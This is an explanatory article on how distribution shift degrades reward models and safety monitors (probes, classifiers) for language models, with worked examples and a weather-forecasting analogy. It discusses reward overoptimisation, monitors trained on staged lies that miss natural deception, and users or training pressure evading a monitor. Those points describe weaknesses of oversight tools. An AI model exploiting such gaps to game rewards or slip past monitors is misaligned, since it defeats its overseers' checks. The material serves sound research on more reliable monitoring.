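# Distribution Shift Between Training Data and Deployed Outputs for Reward Models and Monitors

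## Reward models, monitors and the outputs they judge

Developers of large language models use other learned models to judge what the language models write. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for the answer's quality. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A monitor reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags any that are concerning, such as help with a cyberattack or a false report to the user. Both are scorers, meaning models that learn to judge text, usually from labelled examples. The language model being judged is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose what to do.

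A scorer's accuracy holds, at best, for texts like those it was trained on. Those texts are often cleaner than the outputs it later judges, because someone else wrote them, a researcher staged them, or an older version of the policy produced them. Statisticians call this kind of difference distribution shift, where the distribution is how often each kind of text appears.

### Training a reward model

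The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model to imitate example answers. That model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, a person marks the better answer in each pair, and the reward model learns from these choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers. In some pipelines, another AI model marks the better answer instead of a person.

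People compare answers because grading them is harder to do consistently. Annotators often do not know how to put a number on an answer, as Casper, Davies and colleagues note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and different annotators' numbers agree poorly. To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

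P(a beats b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as a's lead grows. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

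For example, a reward model might score two summaries of a news story, giving summary a 1.2 and summary b 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the scores imply a 69% chance that a labeller picks a. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller picked a, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller picked b. Training on a choice of a widens the gap between the scores slightly, while training on a choice of b narrows it with an update more than twice as strong, because the update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the summary the labeller didn't pick (0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second).

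This loss does not set a zero point for the scores. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant could even differ between prompts, since each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. A developer can therefore learn little from a score of 3 without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

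The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them and that it doesn't matter which annotator did the labelling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that real preferences often violate these assumptions. Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which labellers always value one type of answer at 1. They value a second type at 10 when they notice its merit, which is 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The second type is worth more on average (4 against 1) but loses 60% of the comparisons.

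For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, some developers do without the pairs and train the reward model to predict whether an answer, or each step of it, is correct.

### Putting the score to use

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed far enough, this can end in repetition or nonsense with an excellent score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, most often the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started:

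adjusted reward = R(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the policy, subtracts each answer's log probability under the reference from its log probability under the policy, and averages the results. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that gives them 0.5 each has a KL of 0.51, while one that swaps the reference's probabilities has a KL of 1.76. With the weight β at 0.1, the penalty for the swap is 0.18, so the swapped policy does better than the reference on the training objective only if its average score is higher by more than that.

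The KL penalty is largest where the policy often produces outputs that the reference model almost never would. In the standard recipe, the reference is also the model whose answers the labellers compared, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the reward model's training data, as Ackermann and colleagues observe. The penalty limits drift but does not eliminate it, and training can still lead to overoptimisation, where the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

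Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model's score without changing the policy's parameters. The policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the selection stricter, which favors answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good.

### Monitors and how to count their errors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, describes several monitor designs. The quickest to set up is a prompted language model. The operator gives it the conversation and a fixed instruction, such as to decide whether the user wants help with an attack, and the model returns a verdict. This takes no training data, but running a second model of similar capability on every exchange can double the cost.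 A trained classifier is a language model, often a smaller one, fine-tuned on labelled examples to return a probability.

A linear probe is smaller still. As a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies the activations at one layer by learned weights, averages over the tokens and passes the result through a sigmoid to produce a score. Because the policy has already computed the activations, running the probe adds almost no computation. However, a probe is specific to the model it was trained on, and retraining the policy can change the activations for the same text and therefore the probe's score. Operators can also combine monitor designs in a cascade, where the probe handles the clear cases and only those with uncertain, mid-range scores go to a prompted language model.

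A probe or classifier returns a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose such a monitor has checked 10,000 outputs, 100 of them bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, here 80%. Some papers report its complement, the false negative rate, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, here 5% (495 of 9,900). Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are correct, which is only 14% here (80 of 575) because harmless outputs far outnumber bad ones.

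Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more harmless ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly drawn bad output scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. For example, if bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding 0.1 to every score doesn't change it, but may produce many more alarms if the threshold stays the same.

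### Why training data is cleaner than deployed outputs

Lambert distinguishes a strict and a loose use of "on-policy". In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy only if the exact current version of the policy produced it. In preference tuning, researchers often also count data from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The strict use is the one that matters for a scorer, because an earlier checkpoint may write quite differently. By that definition, text by people, other models or earlier versions of the policy is off-policy.

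Much of the training data for scorers is off-policy because the model being scored didn't write it. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that developers almost always train probes on synthetic conversations. They give an off-the-shelf language model a definition of the concept and an example, and it writes the conversations. They use synthetic data because real labelled conversations are hardest to find for the concepts they most want to monitor.

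Misbehaviour is the extreme case because examples of it are so scarce. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) describe a field with abundant examples of good conduct and only a handful of bad. Researchers therefore stage misbehaviour, for instance by instructing a model to lie or planting an attack in ordinary material. Kramár and colleagues generated training conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns, and built test cases by inserting harmful requests before, after or in the middle of large bodies of code. These are reasonable stand-ins, but a staged lie may carry signs of the staging, such as the instruction to lie or unnaturally blunt wording. A scorer can come to rely on those signs and miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

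Demonstrations have a different gap, which is that they contain only solved problems or completed tasks. They include none of the half-right answers, abandoned attempts or loops of the same error that a working policy also produces. Adding crude wrong answers for contrast helps only to a limited extent, because the scorer still has no near misses to compare with successes.

Training data can also differ from deployed outputs in length. Checkervarty caps conversations at 1,024 tokens. Kramár and colleagues train most of their probes on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts in their tests average more than 900,000 tokens. They train on short prompts because the activations for a full set of long ones do not fit in the memory of the training chips. For reward models, long conversations take labellers more effort, so including them reduces either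 the quantity or the quality of feedback. Casper and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent to the method.

All of these gaps exist before the scorer is used, and a developer can in principle measure them in advance. Using a reward model in reinforcement learning creates another gap. The reward model's labelled answers come from the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, so the data and the policy match at the first update. Ackermann and colleagues explain that every later update changes the policy, while the reward model keeps the parameters that best fitted the old answers. Updates favour whatever scores high, including whatever the reward model overrates, so they tend to move the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores least accurately.

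The obvious remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's new outputs, but the reward model's errors affect which outputs are available to label. Features it overrates become increasingly common in the new data and features it underrates disappear, so labellers can't choose a better alternative that the policy has stopped writing. Casper and colleagues call this feedback between the two models auto-induced distributional shift.

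Most of the gaps between a monitor's training data and the outputs it judges are there from the start. That changes if a developer trains the policy against the monitor's score, or if users search for wordings that evade it. Best-of-n sampling is an intermediate case, because the policy stays fixed but users see only the answers that the reward model scores highest. Even a reward model trained on the policy's own outputs is therefore tested on unusual cases.

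### Three types of shift

A distribution shift can change which outputs appear, how many of them are bad, or what counts as bad. These changes call for different remedies.

In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose a reward model is trained on short summaries, and after some reinforcement learning the policy writes mostly long ones. Long summaries are now more common, but the quality of any given one is unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift. They attribute the damage to the shift combined with a reward model that cannot match human judgement everywhere, so the parameters that fit the old answers best are no longer the best for the new ones.

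A change in base rate alters the share of outputs that are bad, but not what the bad or harmless outputs look like as groups. Many training sets are designed so that half the outputs are bad. On 10,000 outputs split evenly, the monitor in the table above would raise 4,000 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be right. If one output in a hundred were bad, only 14% of its alarms would be right, with the same threshold and the same true and false positive rates.

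The correct label can also change. Suppose a company forbids its model to explain a certain software flaw, then lifts the ban once the vendor has repaired it. The same explanation is a violation before the ban is lifted and acceptable afterward. Human preferences also change, though more slowly, and Casper and colleagues list this as one reason a fixed reward function represents a person poorly. In these cases the old labels become false, and the developer needs new ones. Under covariate shift or a change in base rate, the old labels remain true, so the developer can try methods that reweight or rescale what is already there.

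These changes rarely occur one at a time in deployment. For a probe trained on a balanced set of staged lies, the lies in real traffic are both different and far less common. If a smaller share of the probe's alarms are correct, either change could be responsible. The true and false positive rates help distinguish the two, because a change in base rate alone leaves both rates unchanged.

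## How weather forecasters choose between clean and model-made training data

Weather forecasters faced a similar choice of training data decades before large language models. A numerical weather prediction model simulates the atmosphere on a computer, starting from its current state and calculating later ones. The models of the 1960s mostly forecast pressure patterns and winds well above the ground, at grid points more than 300 km apart, while the public wanted to know tomorrow's high temperature in town. Forecasters used regression equations to estimate local weather from these large-scale forecasts, a step meteorologists now call statistical post-processing. The equations can also correct consistent errors, such as forecasts that run two degrees too cold at one airport.

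Fitting such an equation requires past inputs and the local weather that went with them. Weather stations supply the local weather. For the inputs, forecasters can use measurements of the atmosphere or archived forecasts from a model. The measurements are clean and go back decades. The archived forecasts contain the model's errors, but so do the forecasts that the equation will later take as input.

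### Perfect prog and MOS

Perfect prog, short for "perfect prognosis", uses the measurements. William Klein of the US Weather Bureau championed it for two decades, and he and his colleagues published a regression version in 1959. Forecasters first fit the local weather to conditions observed at about the same time. To make a forecast, they keep the coefficients and put the model's forecast conditions where the observed ones had been:

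fit: local weather = a₀ + a₁ × (observed condition 1) + a₂ × (observed condition 2) + …

apply: predicted weather = a₀ + a₁ × (forecast condition 1) + a₂ × (forecast condition 2) + …

The name comes from this substitution, which treats the model's output as if it were perfect (*Glossary of Meteorology*, *Perfect prognostic*).

Model output statistics (MOS) uses archived forecasts in both steps:

fit: local weather = b₀ + b₁ × (forecast condition 1) + b₂ × (forecast condition 2) + …

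apply: predicted weather = b₀ + b₁ × (forecast condition 1) + b₂ × (forecast condition 2) + …

Both methods fit the coefficients by minimising the sum of squared errors over the record. Early MOS developers chose the inputs one at a time, as Dallavalle (2020) recounts in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. They started with the input that explained the most variation in the weather, then kept adding whichever explained the most of the remaining variation. For maximum temperature, they settled on ten inputs. For rain, they coded wet periods as 1 and dry periods as 0, so the equation gave an approximate probability, which was occasionally below 0 or above 1.

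Klein measured the weakness of perfect prog as early as 1948, in a study of winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley. According to *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020), Klein's method picked the correct rainfall class about two-thirds of the time when given observed pressure maps, but only about a quarter of the time when given forecast maps. It did better than an official forecaster with the observed maps and worse with the forecast maps. Klein concluded that the forecast maps had to improve. Glahn, who joined the Weather Bureau in 1958, concluded instead that the equations should be fitted to the forecasts themselves. He could not do this at first because it required a long archive from a single model, and the models were changing too fast.

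When Glahn and his colleague Dale Lowry presented MOS in 1968, they said that the model should have changed little while the archive accumulated and should still be essentially the same when forecasters use the equations. Their paper on MOS followed in 1972. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, calls MOS the "gold standard" under ideal circumstances, but points out that those circumstances require a frozen model, which cannot improve.

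### A worked example

Let X be tomorrow's temperature at a station minus the seasonal average, scaled to have a variance of 1. The model forecasts F = X + E, where the error E has mean 0, variance v and no correlation with X. Both methods predict X by multiplying F by a slope.

Perfect prog fits its slope on observations. In this simplified case the observed condition is X itself, so the slope is 1. MOS fits its slope on forecasts, and least squares gives

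slope = Cov(X, F) / Var(F) = 1 / (1 + v)

which is 0.5 when v is 1. For any slope b, the mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + b² × v

The first term is the error from scaling down a real signal, and the second is the error passed on from the model. A slope of 1 makes the first term zero but keeps all of the second. A slope of 0.5 loses some of the signal but removes three-quarters of the second term.

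Now suppose the forecasting centre upgrades its model and the error variance falls from 1 to 0.25:

| Method | Slope | Error before the upgrade (v = 1) | Error after the upgrade (v = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prog | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| MOS fitted to the old model | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.3125 |
| MOS refitted to the new model | 0.8 | – | 0.20 |

Before the upgrade, MOS has half the error of perfect prog. After the upgrade, the old MOS slope scales the forecast down too far, so perfect prog has the lower error even though neither equation has changed. A refitted MOS has a lower error than both.

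After a small enough upgrade, the old MOS slope still has a lower error than perfect prog, which is fitted to clean data. Perfect prog does better only when v is below one-third. At v = 0.5, the old slope's error is 0.375 and perfect prog's is 0.5. The old slope's advantage would be larger if the new model were worse than the old one.

Corrections for regular errors can also become outdated. If the old model's forecasts were two degrees too cold, MOS would add two degrees to correct them. If the upgrade fixed that error, MOS would still add two degrees, making its forecasts too warm.

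The MOS slope also pulls forecasts towards the average, which matters for warnings. If X and E follow normal distributions, X exceeds 2 on 2.3% of days. Before the upgrade, MOS forecasts exceed 2 on only 0.2% of days, and perfect-prog forecasts on 7.9%. Although MOS has the lower squared error, it would miss nearly every extreme day at that threshold. *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output* (Wilson and Casati, 2020) reports that Canadian MOS forecasts drifted towards the average at ranges of several days, and that the Canadian centre kept perfect prog for forecasts by category because its more extreme forecasts served as an alert.

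### Combining a long clean record with a short model archive

The example assumes exact slopes for both methods. Real equations are estimated from limited data, and perfect prog usually has far more of it than MOS. In *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe worked out the consequences for linear equations and found that MOS is free of bias and has a lower error variance than perfect prog. Their result applies to forecasts from the model that supplied the archive, so it doesn't cover forecasts made after that model is upgraded.

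They also compared a third method, which uses two regressions. The first predicts a reanalysis from the model's forecast. (A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists make by running decades of observations through one fixed system.) The second predicts the local weather from the reanalysis:

step 1: reanalysis condition = f(forecast condition)

step 2: local weather = g(reanalysis condition)

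In the worked example, f has a slope of 0.5 and g a slope of 1, so together they reproduce MOS. With real data, the two-step method and MOS differ. Only f needs an archive of model forecasts, while g can be fitted to about 50 years of reanalysis. Marzban and colleagues found that both methods are unbiased and that the two-step method has a somewhat higher error variance. Its estimates are more certain, however, because its sample is larger. Kalnay expects f to be easier to fit than g, since a few numbers should be enough to describe a model's bias and its loss of skill with time. After a model upgrade, forecasters have to refit only f.

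The calculation by Marzban and colleagues also shows how uncertainty grows when an input is unlike the training data. With one input, the variance of the fitted prediction is proportional to

(1 / N) × (1 + d²)

where N is the number of training cases and d is the distance of the new input from the training average, in standard deviations. At d = 3 the variance is ten times what it is at the average, so a forecaster would need ten times as many cases to be equally sure. For MOS, d is the distance from the model's average forecast. For perfect prog it is the distance from the average observed condition, so a model whose forecasts drift away from the real climate makes perfect prog less certain even before its errors are counted.

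A combination that takes less work feeds the perfect-prog prediction into a MOS equation as one more input. Vislocky and Young (1989), in *The use of perfect prog forecasts to improve model output statistics forecasts*, tested this on rain forecasts for four stations in Pennsylvania, hoping that the longer record behind perfect prog would add information about local climate. All three versions did slightly better than MOS alone, with a probability of between 6% and 33% that the gain was due to chance. Six months of test forecasts were too few to show whether the combination helps.

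### What happened when forecast models changed

The best evidence on outdated statistical fits comes from the American and Canadian weather services, which both switched between training on clean data and training on model-made data as their forecasting models changed.

Dallavalle reports that the first MOS temperature forecasts in the United States were about as accurate as perfect prog. Glahn and Lowry suspected that changes to the model while they were collecting their archive had left some bias. Erickson and Carroll, of the US National Weather Service, describe a clearer case in forecasts several days ahead. In 1985 the service fitted MOS equations to one global model's output and applied them to its successor's. The resulting temperature forecasts were never as accurate as the old perfect-prog ones, possibly because of the change of model. In 1992 the service introduced a calibrated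 form of perfect prog, which was more accurate than both. Once it had an archive from the newer model, it fitted MOS again, and in tests the new equations beat the calibrated perfect prog. By January 1995 the whole set of forecasts used MOS.

The results in the worked example followed this order, with a stale MOS losing to perfect prog and a refitted MOS beating perfect prog even after calibration. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the equations also changed in other ways between rounds, but Canada's experience suggests the same pattern.

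Canada introduced MOS in 1986, after several years with a stable model. Wilson and Casati report that the MOS wind forecasts got worse when tested on a new model that same year. A second forecast model then came into use, and both kept changing, so maintaining a separate archive for each became too expensive. By 1989 Canada had replaced all its MOS forecasts with perfect prog. For wind, it also tuned the perfect-prog equations on a small sample from the newest model. The tuned forecasts beat the older MOS by about 1.5 knots in speed and 7 to 10 degrees in direction, although part of the gain came from a better choice of inputs. The tuning should have been repeated after each model change, but the same equations ran until 2000. Wilson and Casati are sure that the equations' quality fell in that time, although no forecasters complained.

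Perfect prog also served as a stopgap in the United States. The weather service introduced perfect-prog equations for its Nested Grid Model (NGM) in May 1987 and replaced them with MOS in June 1989, according to Grumm, Holmes and Villani's *An Evaluation of short-term MOS and short-term Ensemble MOS Temperature Forecasts*. The switch shows that the service preferred MOS once it had a suitable archive, but not how much accuracy it gained.

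*A Case Study of Perfect Prog vs MOS POP Forecasts* (1989) examines a forecast from those two years in which perfect prog gave Albany, New York, a 30% chance of rain and MOS gave it 70%. The perfect-prog figure came from the NGM and the MOS figure from an older model, but the two models' forecasts of humidity and rainfall were both accurate and very similar. The paper attributes the gap to the way developers had built the perfect-prog equations, which could badly underestimate the chance of rain in certain conditions. One case from two different models proves little about the methods in general, but it shows that equations can disagree by 40 percentage points on nearly the same input.

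### Updating MOS as the model changes

By the mid-1990s, the Canadian weather service's perfect-prog forecasts had become poor enough, especially at short range, that it looked for a form of MOS that could keep up with model changes. In 2000 it began using updateable MOS for temperature. Updateable MOS fits each equation to a weighted mixture of forecasts from the old and new models.

Least squares needs only certain totals from the data (sums, squares and products of the variables), so the system stores these totals and updates them daily. It can then recalculate the equations about once a week without going back to the raw archive. After a model change, it starts a new set of totals. New cases enter the equations once there are about 30 of them, each with more weight than an old case. The old cases keep the coefficients steady while the new sample is small, but they lose weight as new cases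 accumulate, and the system drops them at around 300 new cases.

A major change to the Canadian model in September 2001 provided an early test of updateable MOS. The new version had run alongside the old one for six weeks before the switch, so the first equations were fitted partly to about 35 cases from it. In the three weeks after the switch, updateable MOS explained 2 to 3 percentage points more of the variation in temperature than perfect prog. It also slightly overcorrected the temperature bias, as one would expect from equations still fitted mostly to data from the old model.

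Grumm and colleagues describe a related precaution at the American service. Before an upgraded model went live, developers ran MOS in parallel with it to check that the forecasts stayed at least as accurate.

Kalnay describes a faster method called adaptive regression, which adjusts the coefficients after every forecast in proportion to the latest error. She tested it on day-ahead temperature forecasts for eight American stations in July and August 1997. The raw model had a root-mean-square error of 5.36 °C. Adaptive regression with a single input reduced this to 3.07 °C and needed only a few days to settle. MOS, with more than ten inputs and several years of training data, reduced it to 2.29 °C. Adaptive regression therefore achieved about three-quarters of MOS's improvement with very little data, and it would recover much sooner from a model change.

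### AI weather models

Weather centres now also run AI models, which learn to forecast from past data instead of simulating the physics. Many learn from reanalysis, so their training data are clean in the sense used here. In use, a typical AI model forecasts one step ahead from the current state of the atmosphere, then uses each output as the input for the next step, so its errors can build up.

Corrections fitted to the model's own forecasts still help. *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied a post-processing system that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had built for physics-based models, unchanged, to AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The system corrects each forecast using the previous 30 days of the same model's forecasts. Over about 16 weeks and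 569 weather stations, it improved AIFS's accuracy about as much as that of ECMWF's physics-based models. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI and physics-based forecasts both still often contain systematic errors that need correction.

Some errors remained in the Australian test. The system treats a gridded estimate of the weather as ground truth, but that estimate is biased compared with station observations. The remaining bias also changed with the forecast range. Trotta and colleagues suggest that the 30-day window may be the cause, because a ten-day forecast has to rely on a correction at least ten days older than the weather it predicts. Refitting the correction every day doesn't remove errors in its labels or the delay before they arrive. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) addresses known biases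 in gridded estimates by training the forecast model itself partly on direct observations.

Researchers who downscale forecasts, adding local detail to coarse ones, still differ over whether to train on clean data or on forecasts. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) follows the perfect-prog design, training its networks on reanalysis and then applying them to forecasts from one AI model and one physics-based model. On reanalysis inputs, its simpler networks cut the average temperature error from 2.04 °C to between 0.83 and 0.92 °C. Like Klein's two-thirds, those figures come from clean inputs and may not hold for forecasts, which the paper tests separately. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on pairs of past forecasts at low and high resolution. This is difficult at longer ranges,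 because the two forecasts in a pair diverge until they no longer describe the same weather.

One correction can also serve several models. *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) applied its method to three AI models and two physics-based ones, and reduced the error at nearly all forecast ranges. For wind, it improved the AI models' forecasts by about 3% to 8%. These gains are relative to uncorrected forecasts, so the paper does not show how much more a separate correction for each model would have gained.

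### What carries over to reward models and monitors

None of these weather papers discusses language models, so the correspondence below is an analogy and not a research finding:

| Weather forecasting | Scoring a language model |
|---|---|
| Forecast model | Policy |
| Archived forecasts | On-policy data |
| Observed conditions | Off-policy data, such as text by people or other models |
| Weather that occurred | Correct label |
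| Perfect-prog equation | Scorer trained on off-policy data |
| MOS equation | Scorer trained on on-policy data |
| Upgrade of the forecast model | Update of the policy |

The analogy works best for the cues that a scorer relies on. Suppose a reward model for mathematics has learned that answers ending with a check of the result are usually right. Such answers are correct 95% of the time when experts write them but only 60% of the time when the policy does. A reward model trained on the experts' answers overrates the policy's checked answers by 35 percentage points, whereas one trained on the policy's answers rates them correctly on average. If further training raises the policy's figure to 85%, the reward model trained on its old answers rates the new ones 25 points too low, and the one trained on the experts' answers rates them only 10 points too high. Like the MOS slope, the cue's predictive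 value depends on the source of the data and changes when that source changes.

A weather correction has to depend on the model's track record, because nobody can tell from a forecast alone whether it will come true. But whether a mathematical solution is correct depends only on the solution and the problem, so a scorer that could check every step would need no cues about the author and would work equally well on anyone's answers. On-policy data should therefore matter most where the scorer cannot check the answer itself.

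The Canadian experience also suggests that after a policy update, a developer could keep the labels from the previous version at reduced weight while new ones accumulate. This resembles retraining a reward model in rounds. The thresholds of 30 and 300 cases won't apply, though, because they suit equations with about ten coefficients, and a scorer built on a language model may have billions.

Wilson and Casati warn that the gridded analyses used as clean data in perfect prog carry the climate of whichever model helped produce them, especially where observations are sparse. Synthetic conversations used to train a monitor likewise carry the style of the model that wrote them.

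The analogy fails in two places, and the first is the supply of labels. A weather service records the actual weather at every station each day, which gives it labels for its earlier forecasts with no extra work. It can also run a new model on past dates and compare the results with recorded weather, so it has an archive for the new version before launch. Erickson and Carroll's group extended a short archive with such forecasts. A developer can run a new policy on old prompts just as easily, but somebody has to label the new answers unless the task has a fixed answer key or an automatic test. Labels can be even harder to get for a monitor, because a successful deception may never be discovered.

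The analogy also fails because meteorologists upgrade a forecast model to bring it closer to the real atmosphere, not to raise the output of a MOS equation. In the worked example, the upgrade reduced even the stale MOS equation's error, from 0.50 to 0.3125. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, so an update can make true quality worse, as in overoptimisation. If the policy isn't trained against a monitor and users don't try to evade it, the monitor is closer to the weather case, because its errors change only as a side effect of policy updates.

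## Why accuracy on training data fails to carry over

A reward model is far more flexible than a weather equation. This removes one cause of failure, but others remain even for a very large model with unlimited labels. If the model learned the true relationship, it wouldn't matter who wrote the training data, but flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The best fit changes with the policy

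A model class is the set of functions a model can represent as its parameters vary. Statisticians call the class well specified if it contains the true relationship and misspecified if it doesn't. Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are misspecified, so training finds a compromise that depends on the outputs it has to fit. Their argument compares two sets of parameters:

θ° = the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the first policy's outputs

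θ* = the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's outputs

More labels on the first policy's outputs bring the reward model closer to θ°. But reinforcement learning needs accurate scores for the current policy's outputs, and for those θ* is best by definition:

loss of θ° on current outputs ≥ loss of θ* on current outputs

The two losses are equal at the first update, when the policies are identical, but typically differ afterward. The reward model's parameter estimates are inconsistent, meaning they don't approach the right values as the data grow without limit. The policy updates that depend on its scores are generally inconsistent too, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

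For example, suppose the quality of a summary is 6x − x², where x is its length in units of 50 words. Quality rises up to length 3 and then falls. The reward model can represent only straight lines, and for simplicity it learns from known quality by least squares. The first policy writes summaries of lengths 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and a later policy does the same with lengths 4, 5 and 6.

| Length | True quality | Line fitted to the first policy | Line fitted to the later policy |
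|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.33 | 20.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.33 | 16.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.33 | 12.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.33 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.33 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 15.33 | 0.33 |

The line fitted to the first policy is off by at most 0.67 on that policy's summaries, but by 15.33 at length 6. It also gives higher scores to the later policy's longer summaries, although their quality falls with length. Adding a million labels on short summaries would not change the line.

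*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, found a similar drift towards longer answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the score used in training rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the generation limit. The damage was milder than in the table, where the true reward fell.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate their argument with a policy that picks points on a plane and a reward model with only four hidden units. The true reward improved at first, then worsened as the policy moved away from the reward model's training points. Their inequality doesn't determine how large this effect will be elsewhere. They also derive an upper limit on the avoidable loss. This limit generally stays above zero even with unlimited data, but the actual loss could still be zero.

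### What a large enough model changes

If the reward model in the example could also use x², three lengths would determine the whole curve, and a model trained only on short summaries would correctly predict the quality of the long ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. Maximum likelihood is ordinary training, such as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. In a well-specified class with enough data, and under some technical conditions, no other method has a worst-case guarantee that is better by more than a constant factor. In a misspecified class this no longer holds, and weighting the training examples can work better.

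Distribution shift still has a cost in a well-specified class because, as with the weather equations, predictions are less certain far from the training data. Ge and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

trace(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of labelled examples. I_S is the Fisher information of the training data, which measures how precisely those data determine the parameters, and I_T is the same quantity for the outputs the model will judge. If the two distributions are the same, the trace equals the number of parameters, which is 3 for the example curve. If the curve is trained on lengths 1 to 3 and applied to lengths 4 to 6, the trace is 489, so the developer would need 163 times as many labels to predict the quality of the long summaries as accurately as the quality of the short ones.

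Researchers disagree about which case is closer to practice. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, whereas *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) holds that misspecification occurs in practice. The straight line in the table was also approximately right on the data it was fitted to, which is a reason for caution about "approximately". Ackermann and colleagues' language-model experiments can't settle the question, because their reward models are trained to imitate a larger one, which makes misspecification likely from the start.

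### Preferences that a single score cannot represent

One kind of misspecification remains however large the network is, because some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
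| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the policy writes each answer equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, because each answer wins as often as it loses.

Now suppose the raters' preferences stay the same, but the policy changes and writes B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. A does well against B, so its average win rate rises to 54%, while C's falls to 46%. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores always reproduce these average win rates. A reward model refitted to the new policy's outputs scores A at about 0.17, B at 0 and C at −0.17. These scores imply a 58% chance that a rater prefers A to C, but only a third of the raters do.

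This is an instance of the paper's theorem. If no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the preferences exactly, there is another policy that writes the same answers at different frequencies and leads to different best-fitting scores. The paper also says more broadly that a reward model depends on the distribution of its training data, but if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited data from either policy give the same differences between scores.

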